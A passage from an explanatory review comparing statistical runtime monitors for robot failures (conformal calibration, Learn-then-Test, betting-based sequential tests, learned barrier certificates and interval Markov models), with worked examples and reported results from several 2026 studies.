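| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 31.1%, 46.1% | 4 of 10, 0 of 14 |

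On new episodes of seen tasks, both targets held in every certified run. Conformal calibration stayed within its limit in 57 to 71 per cent of runs, which is about what the theory predicts for a guarantee that holds on average. The average rates were close to their targets.

Learn-then-Test abstained on all 14 runs at the 10 per cent limit and on 4 to 7 runs at limits of 15 per cent or more. Podolinsky and colleagues set the detection targets at the highest levels that at least half the runs could certify, which partly explains the abstentions. Lower targets might have reduced them, but some of the certified pairs are already weak. A monitor that raised an alarm at random at the start of 15 per cent of episodes would meet both targets in the 15 per cent row. The real monitor performed much better than that certificate guarantees, detecting 39 per cent of failures early with 5 per cent false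 alarms.

Certification also reduces early detection. At the 20 per cent limit, the certified thresholds detected 58 per cent of failures on seen tasks early, while conformal calibration detected 73 per cent.

Neither method's guarantee holds on unseen tasks, because those episodes are not exchangeable with the calibration episodes. Learn-then-Test stayed within its limits far more often, but mainly because its thresholds were stricter. Conformal calibration with a 10 per cent target behaved almost the same as Learn-then-Test with a 20 per cent limit. On unseen tasks, the false alarm rates were 15.6 per cent for conformal calibration and 15.5 per cent for Learn-then-Test, and the early detection rates were 35 and 37 per cent. An engineer who expects unfamiliar tasks could get most of the same protection by choosing a stricter conformal target.

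The certified rates also give a lower bound on the probability that an alarm is correct. About 58 per cent of the calibration episodes were failures, so with a false-alarm limit of 20 per cent and a detection target of 35 per cent, at least 71 per cent of alarms would be correct. If only 5 per cent of episodes failed in use, the lower bound with the same targets would be 8 per cent.

Podolinsky and colleagues also tested a monitor that compares Mahalanobis distances to two Gaussians, one fitted to successful steps and the other to failed ones. They scored each monitor by its average early-detection rate over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 per cent. In the runs that held out a whole skill, the Gaussian monitor scored 71 on seen tasks, slightly above the probe's 68. On the unseen skills it scored 16 and the probe 39, while random alarms would score up to 20. Calibration that assumes no distribution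 cannot correct a score that ranks new episodes this badly.

On a real robot arm, each run left only 12 to 14 successful episodes for calibration. Even if none of 14 successes raised an alarm, this version of Learn-then-Test could not certify a false-alarm limit below 35 per cent. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore left the real robot out of their calibration test.

### Monitoring by betting

Sequential tests by betting need no calibration episodes. Suppose a manufacturer claims a robot fails on at most 5 per cent of its grasps, and an inspector suspects the true rate is 20 per cent. The inspector starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim on every grasp. A failure multiplies the stake by 0.20/0.05 = 4, and a success multiplies it by 0.80/0.95 = 0.842. If the robot fails on exactly 5 per cent of grasps, the expected multiplier is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1, so the bet is fair.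 If it fails less often, the inspector loses on average.

The inspector raises an alarm when the stake reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. If α is 0.05, the threshold is 20. This 0.05 is unrelated to the claimed 5 per cent failure rate. Three failures within nine grasps are enough to raise the alarm, because 4³ × 0.842⁶ is 22.8. If the third failure comes at the tenth grasp, the stake is 19.2, which is below the threshold.

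Under Ville's inequality, published in 1939, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α if the claim is true. This is because no stopping rule can make a fair or losing game profitable on average. If the stake reached 20 in more than 5 per cent of games, an inspector who stopped there would finish with more than the starting stake of 1 on average. The guarantee therefore holds however long the robot runs and however often the inspector checks. An ordinary 5 per cent test repeated after every grasp would eventually raise a false alarm.

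Detection depends on the size of the bet. If the robot fails on 20 per cent of grasps, the average wait for the alarm is between 21 and 31 grasps. If it fails on 10 per cent, twice the claimed rate, the losses on successful grasps tend to outweigh the gains on failed ones, and in at least a third of cases the stake never reaches 20. An inspector who bet on 10 per cent instead, with multipliers of 2 and 0.947, would eventually detect that robot, after about 150 grasps or more.

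The betting test still assumes that the claim holds at each grasp, whatever happened before it. Suppose the long-run failure rate is 5 per cent but failures come in clusters, because a slippery object causes several failed grasps in a row. After a failure, the next grasp has more than a 5 per cent chance of failing, so the claim is false in the sense the test uses and the false-alarm guarantee no longer applies.

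### Testing a learned safety proof

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses betting to test a safety proof while a system is running. A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a number to every state x of the system. B must never be negative, it must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its expected value at the next step must not be higher than its current value. The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most B(x₀), where x₀ is the starting state. This holds for the same reason that the inspector's stake is unlikely to grow much in a game that does not favour the inspector.

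One of their test systems moves along a line according to

x_new = (0.5 + 1.5ξ) · x · (1 − x²),

where ξ is random and uniform between −1 and 1, and the system is safe while x is between −1 and 1. The function B(x) = x² is a valid certificate. The average of (0.5 + 1.5ξ)² is 1, so the expected value of B at the next step is x²(1 − x²)², which is never more than x². From a start at 0.4, the chance of ever becoming unsafe is therefore at most 0.16.

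Engineers usually cannot derive such a function for a robot, so they train a neural network to satisfy the three conditions on sampled data. The condition on the expected value may then fail in states that the samples missed, or after the robot or its surroundings change.

The monitor bets that B will rise. After each step it multiplies its stake by

1 + λ(B_new − B_old).

The inspector's bet has the same form, 1 + 3.16 × (outcome − 0.05), where the outcome is 1 for a failed grasp and 0 for a successful one. The monitor sets λ before each step. λ is larger when B has been rising steadily and zero when B has been falling. It never exceeds 1/B, so the stake cannot become negative.

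Cao and colleagues tested the monitor from 1,000 starting states, with 1,000 runs of 400 steps from each and α = 0.05. On the example system, with a constant threshold of 20, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9 per cent. A second system with a valid certificate produced no false alarms.

They then tested two invalid certificates. One was correct until a disturbance from step 100 onwards invalidated it, and the other was a trained certificate that was wrong from the start. For these tests they used a threshold that falls from about 1,090 to 20 by the last step, which keeps the false-alarm guarantee and avoids reacting to brief early fluctuations. The monitor raised an alarm in about 47 per cent of runs on each system. For about 80 per cent of the starting states, the alarm rate exceeded the limit guaranteed for a valid certificate.

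### Alarms and danger are different things

An alarm means that the data contradict the certificate, not that an accident will follow. Nearly half of the disturbed system's runs raised an alarm, but none left the safe region. On the system with the wrongly trained certificate, 42.9 per cent of runs became unsafe. Stopping each run at its alarm reduced this to 22.7 per cent, so in more than half of the dangerous runs the alarm came too late or not at all.

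The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. Cao and colleagues state that a system can move towards danger without an alarm if its motion remains consistent with the certificate. Even a valid certificate may allow a 16 per cent chance of becoming unsafe, and if a run becomes unsafe by chance, the monitor has no false claim to detect.

They also tried the monitor on a simulated robot arm controlled by π0.5, a vision-language-action model. They injected faults into 180 runs, such as rotating every motion command by 90 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force. Stopping the arm whenever the monitor raised an alarm reduced the number of runs in which it left its permitted workspace from 83 to 19. In most of the runs the monitor missed, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had accumulated enough evidence.

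This result required a weaker guarantee. The monitor used an α of 0.1, but its threshold started at about 3.7 and rose to 10. The lower initial threshold allowed earlier alarms but raised the limit on false alarms from 10 to 27 per cent per episode. With a constant threshold of 10, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs instead of 19. The monitor raised no alarms in 30 fault-free runs, but this is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 10 per cent.

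The false-alarm limit applies to each episode separately. An operator who wants at most a 5 per cent chance of any false alarm in 100 episodes can divide α by 100, which raises the threshold from 20 to 2,000. Because a winning stake grows exponentially, the alarm then takes only about two and a half times as long to sound.

### Markov models with intervals

A different approach keeps a model of the system but doesn't assume exact probabilities. A hidden Markov model describes a system that moves randomly between states the monitor can't observe directly, with the next state depending only on the present one. A monitor can use this model and the sensor readings so far to calculate the risk of a safety violation within the next few steps. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) replaces each transition probability with an interval, and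 its monitor reports the highest risk under any model within those intervals.

Suppose a gripper starts with a firm hold on a cup. At each step a firm grip becomes loose with a probability between 0.05 and 0.15, and a loose grip drops the cup with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. A touch sensor signals slipping 80 per cent of the time when the grip is loose and 10 per cent of the time when it is firm. After one step the sensor signals slipping. With the middle values, 0.1 and 0.2, the chance that the grip is loose is 0.47 and the risk of a drop at the next step is 9 per cent. With the highest values, the risk is 18 per cent. If the alarm threshold is 10 per cent, a monitor that considers the full range of probabilities raises an alarm, but one that uses only the middle values does not.

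Skurka and colleagues prove that if the true model is inside the intervals, the monitor never reports a lower risk than an ideal monitor would with the same readings and the exact probabilities. Like a minimax filter, the interval-based monitor protects against the worst case in a set, so it can overstate the risk and raise needless alarms when the intervals are wide.

Skurka and colleagues learn the intervals from simulated runs and collect more data where the monitor's answers are too uncertain. The engineer must already know the possible states and the possible transitions between them. They report that, given the same amount of data, their monitors are safer and more accurate than classifiers trained without a model. The guarantee still depends on the intervals, which may not contain the real robot's probabilities if the simulator is unrealistic.

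### What fewer assumptions cost

None of these methods needs a formula for the noise, but each requires something else to be true and has its own price.

| Method | What must hold | What it guarantees | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal calibration | New episodes are exchangeable with calibration episodes | The false-alarm rate, on average over calibration sets | The actual threshold may exceed the target, and detection has no guarantee |
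| Learn-then-Test | The same | False-alarm and detection rates, with a chosen confidence | More data, fewer detections, or no threshold at all |
| Betting | The tested claim holds at every step when the system is healthy | The chance of ever raising a false alarm | Later alarms, and no limit on missed failures |
| Interval Markov model | The true probabilities are inside the intervals | The reported risk is never below the ideal monitor's | A known set of states, and needless alarms when intervals are wide |

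Betting is suited to detecting a slow change in a system that runs for a long time. It is a poor choice for an arm that can leave its workspace in 35 steps, where a calibrated probe could raise an alarm after a single high score. If calibration data are scarce, Learn-then-Test abstains, which at least reveals the shortage, but the operator still has to decide whether to run the robot without a certified monitor.

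An operator can also combine the methods by betting against a calibrated threshold's false-alarm rate. On Podolinsky and colleagues' unseen tasks, the conformal threshold with a 20 per cent target gave false alarms in 37 per cent of successful episodes. A bet that the rate is 37 per cent rather than 20 would detect the excess after about 40 successful episodes on average. The operator would need to know which alarms were false, though, and can't tell whether an episode would have succeeded if the robot stops at every alarm. Some episodes would therefore have to continue after an alarm, in a simulator or somewhere a failure can do no harm.
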